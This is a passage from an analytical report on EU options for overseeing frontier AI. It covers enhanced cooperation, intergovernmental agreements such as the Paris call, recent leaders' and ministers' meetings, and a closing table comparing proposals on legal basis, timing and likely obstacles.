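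Before the group can start work, the Commission must propose the cooperation, Parliament must consent, and the Council must authorise it by a qualified majority of all 27 governments, including those that intend to stay out. Only participating states then vote on the group's laws and are bound by them. Other member states may join later.

Enhanced cooperation is also a last resort. The Council must first conclude that the EU as a whole cannot reach the goal within a reasonable period. In 2011, 25 states went ahead with a common patent after years of failed negotiations, mainly over languages. Spain and Italy challenged the decision and lost in 2013. The patent became available only in June 2023, partly because it needed a new court. The AI proposals are a few months old, and nobody could yet show that the 27 member states had failed to agree on them.

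Where the AI Act already applies, such a group could do little. It could not amend the Act or take over the Commission's exclusive power to enforce Chapter V. It also could not require developers to pass an extra test before selling a model in its nine countries, because the treaty forbids enhanced cooperation that undermines the internal market or creates barriers to trade between member states. Such a test would achieve little if anyone could use the same model from the other 18 countries. The group could set up and pay for a joint evaluation centre, or oblige its members' civilian authorities to share test results. Governments could choose whether to join, but those that did would be legally bound.

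### An agreement outside EU law

Governments can also agree among themselves, without the Commission or Parliament, and include countries outside the EU. The latest example is the Paris call of 9 November. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), its signatories include the EU members Finland, France and the Netherlands, as well as Norway, Canada and Bahrain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. France signed although it had been absent from the September list.

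The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which might hold test methods and stress test results. They also committed to early warning systems for serious cyber incidents and losses of control, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. These commitments are not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that voluntary standards had not worked before without regulators to follow them up.

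The companies also promised to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. That wording suits Canada better than France, because in the EU the Commission is the competent authority for the duties of model developers, and the French government cannot set a rival standard.

A binding treaty would face a similar obstacle. In 1971, in a case about the working hours of lorry drivers, the Court held that member states may not make international commitments that affect common EU rules, and the EU treaties now contain this principle. Finland, France and Canada therefore could not agree by treaty on what a developer must do before it sells a frontier model, because the AI Act already covers that. Only the EU could make such an agreement. The group also could not demand the information that the AI Office collects from developers.

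National security is the most promising subject for an agreement outside EU law because member states have kept control of it. France, the Netherlands and Finland could agree to test models together for military or intelligence purposes, share the results under their own secrecy rules, and invite Norway or the United Kingdom to join. Seven states did something similar for policing in May 2005, when they signed a convention in Prüm, Germany, on exchanging DNA profiles and fingerprints. It took effect between the first members about 18 months later, and in 2008 the EU extended most of it to every member state. The drawback of such an agreement is that countries outside the group, including small ones with no laboratory of their own, may learn nothing from the tests until the EU extends it to them.

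### What leaders and ministers agreed

The 27 EU leaders held their first meeting devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November. Leaders do not normally adopt conclusions at informal meetings like this one. António Costa, the president of the European Council, wrote in his invitation that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed", according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned about AI.

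The leaders agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen castle in Belgium, according to The Brussels Times. They also discussed funding, regulation and risks, but no report of the meeting mentions a decision on incident response, evaluation capacity or a new authority.

Competitiveness came first on the agenda, understandably, because Europe has few developers near the frontier. Its governments are mostly trying to supervise technology that other countries build and could withhold. At a summit in Tallinn shortly before, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, had compared this dependence with Europe's past reliance on Russian energy. Von der Leyen told the leaders that only 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. She estimated that technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion in investment and promised a proposal on how to finance it.

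Governments have been slow here too. The EU plans seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, and hopes to raise about €30 billion for them. In late October the office in charge postponed the bid deadline a second time so that member states could finish their national budget procedures, according to MITK.AM's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026).

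Funding oversight would take little money from the gigafactory plan, since the AI Office's evaluation contracts, at about €9 million, are worth 0.03% of it. Specialists, whom developers and regulators both want to hire, are scarcer than money, and so is the leaders' time. Some investments could serve both AI development and oversight, since evaluators also need computing power and could use part of a gigafactory. New duties on developers are harder to reconcile with cutting red tape. A government that hopes to attract a frontier laboratory may not want to vote for FAST.

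Digital ministers met in Brussels on 1 December, shortly after Amodei had published another essay calling for slower frontier development. Anthropic had also just announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the mathematical problems on which two new encryption standards depend. According to Newsbomb, Tanács told Politico that governments have to act when the head of a single frontier laboratory publishes such an essay. He wanted the EU to speak with one voice and push for an international agreement. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted Europe to help create the framework and rejected the idea that AI safety was only other regions' business.

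Others had different priorities. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, Poland's Dariusz Standerski asked for more investment and automated defences against cyberattacks, while Germany's Karsten Wildberger said that Europe had to catch up in developing advanced models. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, called for closer coordination between governments and industry on cybersecurity. These were individual statements, and the accounts of the meeting record no joint decision.

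### The proposals compared

In the table, estimates for EU laws and recommendations run from a Commission proposal, which none of these plans has yet received.

| Proposal | Legal basis and vote | Likely time | Left to governments | Where it could fail | Could start by recommendation or voluntarily | Needs legislation or a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Team (Hungary) | Article 114: qualified majority and Parliament | 2–3 years | Security clearances | The Commission may not propose it; the EU cannot enforce a stop order in the US | Visits that developers accept | Compulsory access; power to slow or stop development |
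| National contact points (Hungary) | Council recommendation: qualified majority | A few months | Choice of office; what to share | Late appointments; no information from developers | The whole network | A duty on developers to alert it |
| Incident response (Finland and Estonia) | Council recommendation: qualified majority | 3–6 months | Whether to share information or help | Governments keep intelligence to themselves | An AI part of the Cyber Blueprint | A duty to share or assist |
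| Evaluation capacity (Finland and Estonia) | Annual budget or Article 114: qualified majority and Parliament; long-term budget: unanimity | About a year for more staff; several years for an institute | Use of national laboratories and their results | The 2028–2034 budget | Common test methods | A permanent EU institute and its funding |
| Single authority (Estonia) | Article 114: qualified majority and Parliament | 6 years or more until it supervises | Depends on how many cases it takes over | A blocking minority | Joint work by national authorities | Any transfer of supervisory powers |
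| Mandatory testing (September statement) | Article 114: qualified majority and Parliament | 2–3 years | Little | Too few governments in favour; fear of burdening European developers | Independent tests that developers accept | Compulsory independent tests before release |
| International institution (September statement) | Article 218: usually qualified majority and Parliament's consent; national ratification if it covers security | 4 years or more | Whether to ratify the security parts | The US and China stay out | A pilot for incident reports | The institution and its powers to verify |
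| Enhanced cooperation | Article 20 TEU: qualified majority of all 27 and Parliament's consent | Several years | Whether to join | The Council does not accept that it is a last resort | Informal cooperation among the same states | Binding duties within the group |
| Agreement outside EU law | National treaty powers: consent of each participant | Weeks for a declaration; about 18 months for a treaty | Whether to join and what to promise | Conflict with the AI Act | Declarations such as the Paris call | Binding duties to share security tests |
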